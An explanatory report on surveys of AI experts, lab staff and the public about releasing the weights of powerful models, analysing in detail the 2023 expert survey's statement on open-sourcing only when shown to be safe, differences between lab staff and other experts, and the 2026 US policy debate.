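# Surveys of AI experts, lab staff and the public on releasing powerful model weights

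## What releasing model weights means, and how surveys measure opinion on it

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A developer who publishes them lets anyone download the model, run it and change it. Since 2019, several groups of researchers have surveyed people on whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. Respondents include machine-learning researchers, staff of frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models), experts on AI governance and members of the public. Their answers are hard to compare because the questions describe different rules, often under the same name, "open-sourcing", and most refer to "powerful" models without defining the word.

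### What a person gets with the weights

A language model converts text into numbers, runs those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions with its weights, and converts the result into a guess at the next word. The code for this arithmetic is short by comparison, and much of what separates one model from another lies in the weights. A large model has a great many of them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*

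A person who has downloaded the weights needs no further help from the developer. Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, points out that many open models run on a laptop. The largest ones need servers, but any company with servers can host them and sell access, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains. The downloader can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. A hospital might do this to teach the model its terminology, while someone else might do it to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests.

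A developer's safety tests before release may not show how a model will behave once people can download and modify it. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) wrote that they knew of no method that reliably stops downloaders from bypassing a model's safeguards. They added that a skilled user can fine-tune new, harmful capabilities into a model without oversight.

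A developer cannot take back a model after releasing its weights, because every download is a complete copy that remains even if the original file is deleted. Seger and colleagues note that if the developer publishes a corrected version, nobody can make users switch to it, and users who want to exploit the flaw have the most reason to keep the old one. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to policymakers that opposes restrictions, also acknowledges that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts this loss of control but argues that export controls can still work, though only at the right chokepoints.

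Krikorian, whose organisation signed the Nvidia letter, argues that being unable to recall released weights matters little, because a lab can cut off only its own customers, and the attackers people fear were never customers. His argument is strongest when an attacker could download an equally good model elsewhere. According to Kommersant's *Победа открытых весов* ("The victory of open weights"), researchers at Princeton hold that an open model's risk should be measured against the existing alternatives, and that in most cases the risk is then small. Krikorian's argument is weaker for a model that is ahead of every open one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open models roughly four months behind the best closed ones, so for at least that long, a lab that keeps a leading model's weights private is withholding something attackers cannot download elsewhere.

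### Three things that open-weight release is not

Open-weight release requires only publishing the weights for anyone to download. Open source in the strict sense also requires the code, information about the training data, and the legal freedom to study, change and rebuild the model. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that open weights need not come with the training data or with unrestricted rights to modify and redistribute the model. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Mozilla also cites a Swiss public consortium that did release its model's weights, data and training code together. Many writers nevertheless use "open source" more loosely. Seger and colleagues define "open-source"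 as free public availability, whatever the licence, and survey questions about "open-sourcing" usually refer to open-weight release too.

Unlike a weight release, API access keeps the weights on the developer's servers. A customer's software sends requests to those servers through an application programming interface (API) and receives the model's answers. The developer can filter requests, close an account or correct a flaw for every user at once. OpenAI offered GPT-4 this way. Regulators can also treat API access and weight releases differently. Shivam reports that China's draft export controls would restrict the transfer of some advanced models but not certain services that foreign customers reach through APIs and websites.

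In a staged release, the developer begins with a small version of the model or a small group of users, watches for harm, and widens access step by step. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, starting with the smallest version in February and ending with the largest in November. Seger and colleagues recommend staged release as one alternative to immediate publication, along with special access for researchers and auditors. The last stage may or may not be publishing the weights. If it is, the developer can stop the release only before that stage.

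### What supporters and critics claim

Supporters say that open weights spread the gains of AI. Startups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one, and a business can keep its data in-house and change supplier. The signatories of the Nvidia letter, many of which have a commercial stake, expect open weights to increase competition and lower prices. They also say open weights improve safety, because outside researchers can look for flaws in a model they hold, and defenders against cyberattacks can use the same capabilities as the attackers. Seger and colleagues, who favour limits, agree that openness has so far had substantial net benefits for most software and AI development.

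Critics say that open weights give anyone access to dangerous capabilities without oversight. Seger and colleagues worry most about help with biological and chemical weapons and about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They write that publication helps defenders more than attackers with ordinary software, but they expect the reverse for AI models as they improve. Finding a model's flaws takes researchers much time and money, repairs are seldom simple, and nobody can make every user install them. A flaw in one widely used model also spreads to the products that other companies build on it. In 2023 they acknowledged that existing models had arguably not yet crossed the threshold for the most extreme harms.

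### Four proposals

Surveys have asked people about four kinds of rule. Under release by default, developers publish a model's weights unless someone gives a good reason not to. Under "release only if shown to be safe", developers must first show that release is safe, and any remaining doubt counts against it.

Release after review means that someone assesses the possible harms before the weights are released. Proposals differ widely on who does the assessing, what standard the model has to meet and what follows from a bad result. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, would give labs an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the labs would publish open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations. Seger and colleagues ask that any assessment also consider what a model could do after fine-tuning. Dario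 Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants mandatory government review of open and closed models alike, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

A ban on releasing models above some level of capability goes further, since no favourable test result lifts it, but it is hard to decide where to set that level. The Chinese draft controls are not a ban, but the thresholds that Shivam lists from them illustrate the options: 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, two trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or a place among the world's ten best models on relevant leaderboards. The first two measure the scale of the model and its training, and only indirectly what the model can do. The third covers ten models however weak or strong the field is. If a survey question uses only the word "powerful", each respondent has to decide which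 models count. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, raises the further problem of whether a government could carry out a ban at all.

To see the differences, suppose a developer has trained a model above the threshold a ban would set.

| Rule | Nobody has assessed the model | Assessors cannot agree | Assessors find it safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release by default | Publish | Publish | Publish |
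| Release only if shown to be safe | Withhold | Withhold | Publish |
| Release after review | Withhold for now | Depends on the terms of the review | Publish |
| Ban above a level of capability | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

A hypothetical respondent runs computer security at a hospital and uses a downloaded model there so that patient records never leave the building. She opposes releasing models by default because she has dealt with too many attacks. She agrees that developers should publish a powerful model only if someone has shown it to be safe. But she disagrees that developers should review a model before release, because she takes this to mean that companies would judge their own models. She also opposes a ban, since it would deny her hospital a model that had passed every test. A pollster would count her as a supporter of restrictions if the survey asked only about proof of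 safety, but as an opponent if it asked only about a ban.

### Why the question is live in 2026

US officials argued over such rules in the summer of 2026. They discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on cloud business for Chinese makers of open-weight models, but backed off for the time being after protests from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting. On 4 August the administration told developers that open-weight models would not go through its new safety tests, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*. The tests are voluntary in any case, and the executive order behind them, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence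 Innovation and Security* of 2 June, authorises no mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. The exemption still had no public text on 10 September, when the White House had reportedly yet to release the testing framework.

 Officials had settled its final version in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Kommersant reports that more than 270 companies and organisations eventually signed the Nvidia letter. The signatures show substantial support but do not measure opinion, because nobody counted those who read the letter and declined to sign. A survey asks everyone in a sample the same question and records how many do not support a position as well as how many do.

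### How surveys count answers

Most of the surveys show people a statement and offer five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Total agreement is the share who answer "somewhat agree" or "strongly agree".

Mean agreement is the average answer on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Suppose that in a group of ten, four people strongly agree, three somewhat agree, one is neutral, one somewhat disagrees and one strongly disagrees. Total agreement is 70%, and the mean is (4×2 + 3×1 + 0 − 1 − 2) / 10 = 0.8. If seven people somewhat agree and three strongly disagree, total agreement is still 70%, but the mean falls to 0.1 because it also reflects how strongly people agree or disagree.

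Both figures depend on whether a survey includes people who answer "don't know" in the total. If 30 of 50 respondents agree, 10 disagree and 10 don't know, total agreement is 60% of all respondents but 75% of those with an opinion, so readers need to check which percentage a survey reports.

What the figures say about anyone beyond the respondents depends on how the researchers found them. In a probability sample they draw people at random from a population, and each person has a known chance of selection: a pollster might pick 1,000 names by lot from a complete register of adults. Chance alone will make such a sample differ somewhat from the population, and the margin of error gives the likely size of the difference. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* agree, the usual 95% margin is

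$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If 60% of 1,000 people surveyed support a rule, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so support in the whole population plausibly lies between 57% and 63%. With 50 people, the margin would be nearly 14 points. This margin accounts only for chance in who was sampled, not for errors caused by people refusing to take part or by acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says.

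In a purposive sample, researchers choose respondents for their expertise. They might list 60 people who have published on AI policy and write to all of them. People not on the list cannot be selected, so the formula does not give a valid margin of error for experts in general, and the result depends on who drew up the list. Researchers accept these limitations because a random sample of 1,000 adults might not include anyone who has worked at a frontier lab. The 2023 expert survey, which included a question about releasing models only if they are shown to be safe, used a purposive sample.

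## Release only if shown to be safe: the 2023 expert survey

In the spring of 2023, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI asked experts whether labs should have to show that releasing a powerful model is safe before they release it. Of the 51 who answered, 43 (84%) agreed and seven disagreed (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*). It is easy to read too much into this agreement, because the rule contains an exception and each respondent had to decide how wide it was.

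### Fifty statements in eleven minutes

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts, and 51 (55.4%) answered between 26 April and 8 May. They drew up the list by choosing sectors, then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and then added some experts from elsewhere. They judged expertise by publications and job, among other signs. About half of the respondents worked at what the researchers called an "AGI lab".

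AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the researchers defined as AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. An AGI lab is an organisation with the stated goal of building it. The researchers named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and also counted Microsoft and Meta because those companies do similar research. "AGI lab" therefore covers much the same companies as "frontier lab".

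Respondents read these definitions and then rated up to 50 statements about what AGI labs should do on the five-point agreement scale, with "I don't know" as a further option. They had to answer 30, including the one on open-sourcing, and could skip the other 20. The median respondent finished the survey in 11 minutes, and respondents rated about 45 statements on average, so a typical respondent spent about 15 seconds on each. That is enough time to react to a proposal but hardly enough to think through how it would apply to a particular model.

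Schuett and colleagues wanted to find out which practices already had broad support. They describe how a practice can become law after companies try out practices, best practices emerge, standards bodies write them down, and legislators take up the standards. Their survey belongs to the second step, when best practices emerge. Respondents rated what a lab should do, so their support for a practice doesn't necessarily mean they would support a law that enforces it.

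A majority of respondents agreed with 49 of the 50 statements. The exception was the proposal that labs notify other labs before deploying a powerful model, with which 42.1% agreed. On average, 85.2% agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed, and the mean score across all 50 was 1.39. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement throughout. *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), one of two reviews commissioned by the evaluation service The Unjournal, similarly cautions against reading abstract agreement as support for implementing the practices. Both reviewers still rated the work highly, according to Pacchiardi and Reinstein's *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (2025).

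Against that background, 84% agreement with a statement is ordinary. The differences between statements are more informative than the level of agreement with any one of them, because the same people rated all the compulsory statements on the same scale.

### Forty-three for, seven against

Statement 37 is against AGI labs open-sourcing a powerful model "unless they can demonstrate that it is sufficiently safe to do so". Of the 51 respondents, 29 strongly agreed and 14 somewhat agreed. One neither agreed nor disagreed, six somewhat disagreed and one strongly disagreed. Nobody chose "I don't know". Total agreement is therefore 43 out of 51, or 84.3%, and total disagreement is 7 out of 51, or 13.7%. The mean follows from the counts:

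$$\frac{29\times 2 + 14\times 1 + 1\times 0 + 6\times(-1) + 1\times(-2)}{51} = \frac{64}{51} \approx 1.25.$$

Schuett and colleagues rank the 50 statements by mean agreement, and this one is 37th. It ranks 20th by the share of people who strongly agreed, 56.9%. The rankings differ because the statement has many firm supporters but also unusually many opponents, who lower the mean. Without the seven who disagreed, the mean would be 1.64. The answers also have the second-highest variance (spread around the mean) of the 50 statements.

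The exact rank deserves little weight. The statement that labs should deploy powerful models in stages has a mean of 1.33, compared with 1.25 for the statement on open-sourcing. That gap is four points in total across 51 respondents, so it would have closed if two of them had answered "somewhat agree" instead of "somewhat disagree" on open-sourcing.

The share who disagreed, 13.7%, stands out more. It is three times the average across the statements, and no statement had more opponents. The five statements with the highest shares of disagreement also differ greatly in how many people were undecided. In the table below, "undecided" combines "neither agree nor disagree" with "I don't know".

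| Statement | Answered | Disagreed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones | 37 | 6 (16.2%) | 10 (27.0%) |
| Let researchers from other labs scrutinise powerful models before deployment | 39 | 6 (15.4%) | 10 (25.6%) |
| Do not open-source powerful models unless shown to be sufficiently safe | 51 | 7 (13.7%) | 1 (2.0%) |
| Treat significant updates like new models | 51 | 7 (13.7%) | 3 (5.9%) |
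| Notify other labs before deploying powerful models | 38 | 5 (13.2%) | 17 (44.7%) |

On notifying other labs, nearly half of those who answered had no view, so the low agreement there reflects doubt at least as much as opposition. On open-sourcing, only one person was undecided. The rest supported the proposal by about six to one, and six of the seven opponents chose the milder form of disagreement. One plausible reason so few were undecided is that experts feel more strongly about open-sourcing than about notifying a competitor, and had already taken sides. Seger and colleagues describe open-sourcing as a deeply held professional and personal value for many AI researchers and developers.

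### More support for checks than for a condition

Several other survey statements concern steps before or around a release. The table shows how many people chose each answer.

| Statement | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Neither | Somewhat disagree | Strongly disagree | Don't know | Total agreement | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits before deployment | 43 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 1.80 |
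| Internal review before publishing research | 38 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 98.0% | 1.69 |
| Deployment in stages | 25 | 22 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 92.2% | 1.33 |
| No open-sourcing unless shown to be sufficiently safe | 29 | 14 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 84.3% | 1.25 |
| API access for independent researchers | 21 | 22 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 84.3% | 1.22 |
| Strongly consider deploying only through an API | 23 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 76.5% | 1.19 |

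Almost all respondents agreed with the statements on audits and internal reviews. A lab does both before it decides, and neither statement obliges it to act on a bad result. A lab could commission an audit, receive an alarming report and still publish the weights without breaking the practice as worded. The review statement is also about research papers, so its 98% agreement doesn't show support for reviewing weights before release. A lab that followed the open-sourcing statement, by contrast, would have to keep the weights private until it had met a standard.

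At least six of the seven who disagreed must have agreed with third-party audits, since 50 of the 51 respondents did. Those six or more did not object to outsiders examining a powerful model before deployment, so their objection was to something else.

Fifty respondents also agreed that labs should put appropriate safety restrictions on powerful models after deployment, such as limits on who can use a model. By the same arithmetic, they included at least six of the seven opponents of the open-sourcing statement. This seems inconsistent, because a lab that has published the weights cannot enforce such limits. These opponents may have read "appropriate" loosely, or thought that legal terms would be enough. One respondent, invited to suggest further practices, proposed responsible AI licences, which forbid certain uses of a released model, along with other practices that allow degrees of openness.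 A licence gives the lab grounds to object to misuse, but it does not stop someone who ignores it.

Another statement in the survey said that labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Forty-seven of the 51 respondents agreed and two disagreed, so at least five of the people who rejected the open-sourcing statement did not reject this one. Under the pause statement, a lab continues until someone finds danger, while under the open-sourcing statement it holds back until someone shows that release is safe. This difference in the burden of proof may explain only part of the difference in responses, since one statement is about development and the other is about release. Still, the responses fit the view that evidence of danger is a reason to stop but a lack of proof of safety is not.

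Respondents strongly backed safety restrictions in general but only "somewhat" backed the particular deployment strategies of staging, API access and limiting open-sourcing. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the statements about these strategies were too general, because the right strategy may depend on the circumstances of each model. This explanation fits API-only deployment best, where eight people were undecided, as one would expect if they wanted to know which model and which users were involved. It fits open-sourcing less well, because people who found that statement too general had two ways to say so and only one person used either. Generality cannot fully explain the weaker support, since the statement about "appropriate safety restrictions" is at least as general and nobody disagreed with it. Respondents can read "appropriate" as whatever they already favour, which is harder to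 do with a statement that names one strategy.

The API statement says that labs "should strongly consider" deploying powerful models only through an API, whereas the other statements say outright what labs should do. According to the survey paper, agreement might have been even lower without this softer wording. The API statement still got less agreement than the one on open-sourcing, perhaps because it has no exception. A lab that deploys only through an API keeps the weights private however well the model does in tests, while the open-sourcing statement lets a lab publish them once it has shown that doing so is safe. At least four respondents agreed with the open-sourcing statement but not with the API statement.

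Part of the gap between the two statements also comes from how the researchers treat "I don't know" answers, which they include when calculating percentages but exclude when calculating means. Four people gave that answer on the API statement and none did on open-sourcing. If those answers are excluded, 39 of 47 respondents (83.0%) supported the API statement, compared with 84.3% for open-sourcing, and the gap falls from nearly eight percentage points to just over one.

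### What would count as showing that a release is safe

The word "unless" puts the burden of proof on the lab. Respondents had to interpret almost everything else themselves, and their interpretations can differ enough to reverse the outcome.

Whether a model is "sufficiently safe" can depend on whether the standard is the total harm it could do or the harm its release would add to what is already possible. The Princeton researchers mentioned earlier would measure the added harm. Suppose a lab finds that its model gives a novice some real help with growing a pathogen, and that a model anyone can already download gives nearly as much. The lab fails the total-harm standard but may well pass the added-harm one.

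The condition also depends on what counts as evidence of safety. Seger and colleagues would not accept good test results from a model with its safeguards on as enough, since downloaders can remove the safeguards. They also concede that developers cannot test the full range of later behaviour before release, because others will fine-tune the model and build it into systems that do not exist yet. Requiring a complete demonstration of safety would therefore amount to a ban, while accepting a few weeks of passable test results would come close to release by default.

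The statement also does not specify who would judge whether a lab had demonstrated safety. It could be the lab's own safety team, an auditor the lab has hired, a regulator or the public. Respondents did support practices that could make up such a demonstration. All but one agreed that labs should test for dangerous capabilities, and 32 of the 37 who answered an optional statement agreed that labs should publish the results of their risk assessments and explain why they accept the remaining risks. But Schuett and colleagues presented these as separate practices, and did not ask whether passing such tests would justify a release or who should have the last word if the lab and an auditor disagreed.

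"Powerful" is just as open to interpretation. Seger and colleagues, in their paper later that year, define highly capable models as ones that perform well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a person or better. Five of the survey's seven authors also worked on that paper, so its definition may be close to what they meant by "powerful". But the respondents answered months before the paper appeared, so it doesn't show how they understood the word.

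A respondent in May 2023 might have taken "powerful" to mean at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. On that reading, the rule would now cover many models whose weights are already public, since Mozilla estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. If "powerful" instead meant the leading models of the day, the rule would cover only a handful at any time, and each would stop being covered once others overtook it. The survey results don't distinguish between experts who had these different meanings in mind.

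Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they also did not specify when labs should adopt the practices, and that some respondents may have thought of the present while others thought of the years when AGI is near. This matters because someone who regarded the models of 2023 as harmless could still want the rule in place before AGI arrived. The risk of releasing a given model can also change. Seger and colleagues expect that some models too risky to publish at first may become safe to publish later, as societies grow more resilient and safety methods improve.

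### Agreement from opposite sides

Two people could both choose "strongly agree" and still disagree about whether any powerful model could meet the condition. An engineer at a small company that builds its products on downloaded models might think the dangers are exaggerated and that a competent lab could show this with a month of testing, so she loses nothing by accepting the condition. A biological weapons researcher might believe that no test can rule out what a determined group could do with the weights, and expect that no powerful model will ever qualify. If a lab published a leading model with a thick safety report, she would approve and he would be appalled, yet both would be counted among the 29.

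Positions in the public debate are an equally poor guide to whether someone would agree with the statement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Yann LeCun, a prominent advocate of open AI, calling the benefits of open platforms for progress, safety and other things "overwhelming". Someone who shares that view might agree with the statement because they think safety is easy to demonstrate, or disagree because they think labs should not have to demonstrate it. CSET also quotes Andrew Ng's objection that licences for large models would impede open-source development and slow innovation. Someone could oppose a licensing law for those reasons and still think that a responsible lab should check its models and withhold the dangerous ones.

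Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, argues in a brief that policy should support open models while funding ways to monitor risks and create safeguards. Monitoring can happen after release and doesn't require proof of safety beforehand, so a reader of the brief could reasonably agree or disagree with the survey's statement. The brief also notes that the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit organisation, has recommended against open release of the most capable models. Someone who follows that advice would probably agree with the survey's statement as a minimum, though the statement allows the release of highly capable models shown to be safe, which the recommendation, as the brief describes it, does not.

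The 84.3% agreement therefore shows only that most of these experts thought a lab should not publish a powerful model without making a case for its safety. It does not show how many would have approved a given release, in 2023 or since. Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents for their reasons, so the seven who disagreed may have objected to the burden of proof, doubted that anyone could meet it, or thought the exception for models shown to be safe was too generous.

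### A title that did not match the statement

Each statement in the survey has a short title. Statement 37 is titled "No open-sourcing" in the paper's appendix, which lists the statements as the researchers used them, and in *New Survey*, the online summary of 5 June 2023 by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues. Everywhere else in the paper they call it "no unsafe open-sourcing", and they explain in a footnote that they changed the title "to avoid misconceptions". They do not say outright that respondents saw the titles, but the appendix and the footnote together suggest that they did.

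If so, respondents saw a title that suggested a ban above a statement that did not propose one. Someone spending 15 seconds on each statement might have responded to the title instead. A person who would accept a release after good tests could have disagreed because of the words "No open-sourcing", in which case the seven include people who supported the actual rule. Some who wanted a ban could also have agreed more strongly than they would have with the conditional wording alone. Finding out which effect was larger would require putting the statement to similar people under a different title.

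The new title no longer suggests a ban, but it could mislead someone who looks only at the paper's charts, where short titles stand in for the full statements. That reader could conclude that one expert in seven favours unsafe open-sourcing, a position almost nobody holds. The seven people who disagreed with the statement were rejecting a rule that keeps a model private until its developer has shown that release is safe. A person can reject that rule and still want every dangerous model withheld.

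## Whether lab staff answered differently from academics and civil society

Lab staff answered the 2023 statement on open-sourcing much as other respondents did, though the groups were so small that the survey could easily have missed a real difference. On a scale from -2 to 2, lab staff averaged 1.24, academics 1.36 and civil society 1.27. Schuett and colleagues use "civil society" for people from think tanks and nonprofits. Lab staff could have been expected to lean either way, because a rule against releasing powerful weights restricts labs and not universities, but also protects labs that sell access from having to compete with free downloads.

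### Twenty-five people from labs, twenty-two from elsewhere

| Group | Mean | Standard error | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | 1.24 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Academia | 1.36 | 0.28 | 11 |
| Civil society | 1.27 | 0.27 | 11 |
| Academia and civil society combined | 1.32 | 0.19 | 22 |

The standard error estimates how much a mean would typically shift if the researchers had drawn a different set of similar people.

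Schuett and colleagues give the size of each of the two smaller groups as 13 in the text of the paper and 11 in the table of sector means. They don't explain the discrepancy. People with two affiliations may account for it, since respondents could choose more than one sector and the 51 of them gave 57 answers. The combined group, labelled "everyone else" in the paper, has 22 members, which matches two groups of 11. Four of the 51 respondents belong to neither the lab group nor the combined one.

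The paper doesn't break down the answers to each statement by sector. For open-sourcing, though, only one breakdown fits the published figures, provided nobody appears in two groups. The 25 lab answers must add up to 31 to give a mean of 1.24, and they must be spread out enough to give a standard error of 0.25. Two combinations meet both conditions without using any answer more often than it was given in the whole survey. One of them has five lab staff somewhat disagreeing, but only six respondents in the survey gave that answer, and two of those must have come from academia and civil society to match those groups' figures, so only the other combination is possible.

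| Group | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Neither | Somewhat disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff (25) | 16 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Academia and civil society (22) | 11 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Total agreement was 80% among lab staff and 91% among other respondents. Lab staff disagreed more often (16% against 9%) but also strongly agreed more often (64% against 50%). These two differences largely cancel out in the means.

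Neither tendency is firm evidence of a divide between lab staff and the others. Of these 47 people, five from labs and two from elsewhere did not agree with the statement. If those seven answers had been distributed at random among the 47 people, a split at least as uneven as five to two, in either direction, would have occurred about 40% of the time.

### How large a difference the survey could have missed

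The gap between lab staff (1.24) and the combined group (1.32) is 0.08. The standard error of that gap combines the standard errors of the two means:

$$\sqrt{0.25^2 + 0.19^2} \approx 0.31.$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the gap:

$$(1.24 - 1.32) \pm 1.96 \times 0.31 \approx -0.7 \text{ to } 0.5.$$

If the other experts average 1.32, lab staff in general would average about 0.6 at the lower end and about 1.8 at the upper end. The lower figure is close to the survey's second-lowest score, 0.64, for the statement that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones. The upper figure is about the score for third-party audits, one of the most popular proposals. The data are compatible with lab staff supporting the rule much less than other experts, somewhat more, or equally.

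To conclude that the groups hardly differ, a researcher would need an interval that contains only differences too small to matter. If differences of up to 0.2 in either direction are too small to matter, and answers vary as much as they did here, a survey would need roughly 230 people in each group to get an interval that narrow, even if it found no gap. Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts in total.

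Because the researchers chose whom to invite instead of drawing names at random, the real uncertainty is larger still.

### Statements on which the groups lay further apart

Lab staff differed from academics and civil society combined by more than 0.08 on several other statements. A negative gap in the table means that lab staff agreed less, and the intervals are calculated as above.

| Statement | Lab staff | Academia | Civil society | Gap | 95% interval |
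|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No open-sourcing unless shown to be sufficiently safe | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.27 | -0.08 | -0.70 to 0.54 |
| Strongly consider deploying only through an API | 1.08 | 1.44 | 1.50 | -0.39 | -0.95 to 0.17 |
| Pause development if dangerous capabilities appear | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 | -0.55 | -0.98 to -0.12 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 | -0.68 | -1.27 to -0.09 |
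| Let researchers from other labs scrutinise models before deployment | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.24 to 1.70 |

Self-interest could explain why lab staff were less supportive of pausing and of notifying governments, since both would slow a lab down or limit its freedom. It doesn't explain the last row well, because letting a rival's researchers inspect a model before launch also burdens a lab, yet lab staff supported that idea more than the other groups did. The API statement is the most directly relevant to weights. Lab staff supported it less than the others did, but the interval for the difference includes zero.

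Of the survey's 50 statements, only those in the last three rows have intervals that exclude zero. Even if the sectors held identical views on everything, about one interval in 20 would exclude zero by chance, or two or three out of 50. Taken alone, then, none of the three shows that the sectors really differ on that point.

Schuett and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons to limit false positives from running many tests. For each statement, they ran a chi-squared test, which compares each group's answers with those expected if the groups thought alike. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if no real difference exists. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The Holm-Bonferroni correction divides that threshold by the number of tests still to be judged, so with 50 tests the smallest p-value must be below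 0.05/50 = 0.001. After this correction, no statement showed a significant difference between groups. Schuett and colleagues warn that with so few people, such tests can be unreliable and miss real differences.

### The reported difference across all 50 statements

The paper reports that lab staff agreed more overall, although no single statement showed a significant difference. Their mean across all statements was 1.54, which the paper describes as significantly higher than both the 1.36 for civil society and the 1.16 for academia.

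These two findings can both be true. If lab staff scored 0.2 higher on every statement, a sample of 47 people would be too small to detect the difference on any single statement, because individual answers vary by much more than that. Pooling the statements gives 2,285 ratings, which averages out much of the variation and makes a small but consistent difference detectable.

However, the pooled test probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Schuett and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test, which pairs every rating from one group with every rating from the other and counts how often the first group's rating is higher. The test assumes that the ratings are independent. But these ratings came from 51 people, and someone who tends to choose "strongly agree" may do so 40 times. A few such people among the lab staff could produce a significant result even if lab staff in general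 are no more likely to agree than anyone else.

The reported means also don't match the paper's own tables. Averaging the published sector results, with each statement weighted by how many people rated it, gives 1.44 both for lab staff and for academics and civil society combined. The test result for lab staff against civil society also looks wrong. The paper reports a U of 1,106,715, but U cannot exceed the number of pairs of ratings with one from each group. With groups of 25 and 13 people rating 50 statements each, that is at most 1,250 × 650 = 812,500. The claim that lab staff agreed more overall is therefore doubtful, and on open-sourcing their mean was slightly lower than that of the others.

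### Which labs the lab staff came from

Thirty-three of the 51 respondents allowed the researchers to publish their names. Eleven of them gave Google DeepMind as their employer and one gave Anthropic. None gave OpenAI, Meta or Microsoft, the other companies the survey counted as AGI labs. If all twelve chose "AGI lab" as their sector, they make up about half of the 25 lab respondents. The employers of the rest are unknown, so it is unclear how many worked at OpenAI or Meta, if any.

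This matters for a question about open-sourcing because the companies' practices differ. In November 2025 Meta was publishing the weights of its frontier models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), while OpenAI and Google had published weights only for models behind the frontier. A Meta engineer who rejected the statement in 2023 might have been defending her employer's strategy, whereas a DeepMind researcher who rejected it would have been asking for more openness than his employer practised. Nobody outside the research team can tell which companies employed the four lab staff who disagreed. Schuett and colleagues also point out that respondents did not speak for their employers.

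### Lab staff since 2023

No known survey from 2024 to 2026 asked lab staff about open weights. The closest is an interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty interviewees gave a clear answer on what labs would do with models capable of doing AI research. Half expected labs to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. Three thought it would depend on the company, and the study contrasts Meta's open-source culture with OpenAI's more closed approach. These are predictions about what labs will do, and researchers who expect secrecy may well disapprove of it. One participant called internal-only deployment "a big risk factor" because outsiders would have less information. Public deployment could also mean API access, with the weights still private.

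The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes a company survey, but its questions cover company policy on matters such as whistleblowing and outside testing before deployment, so the answers can't show how opinion is divided among the companies' staff.

Journalists have reported on staff opinion more directly. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* relays Axios reporting, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have debated whether their companies should release the newest models at all or keep them for internal use. The debate concerns any form of release, including through an API. People who talk to reporters may also be more worried than colleagues who don't.

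### What a company's signature shows

Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Nvidia letter of July 2026 as companies. The letter contains no count of employees for or against releasing powerful models, so it does not show whether their staff favour release.

A company's position also reflects pressures that an employee can ignore when answering an anonymous survey. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), drawing on interviews with a dozen employees across several labs, describes staff urging executives to pause development. Their companies were planning stock-market listings, feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to slow down together, and worried about Chinese competitors. That disagreement was about the pace of development, but the same pressures apply to decisions about releasing weights.

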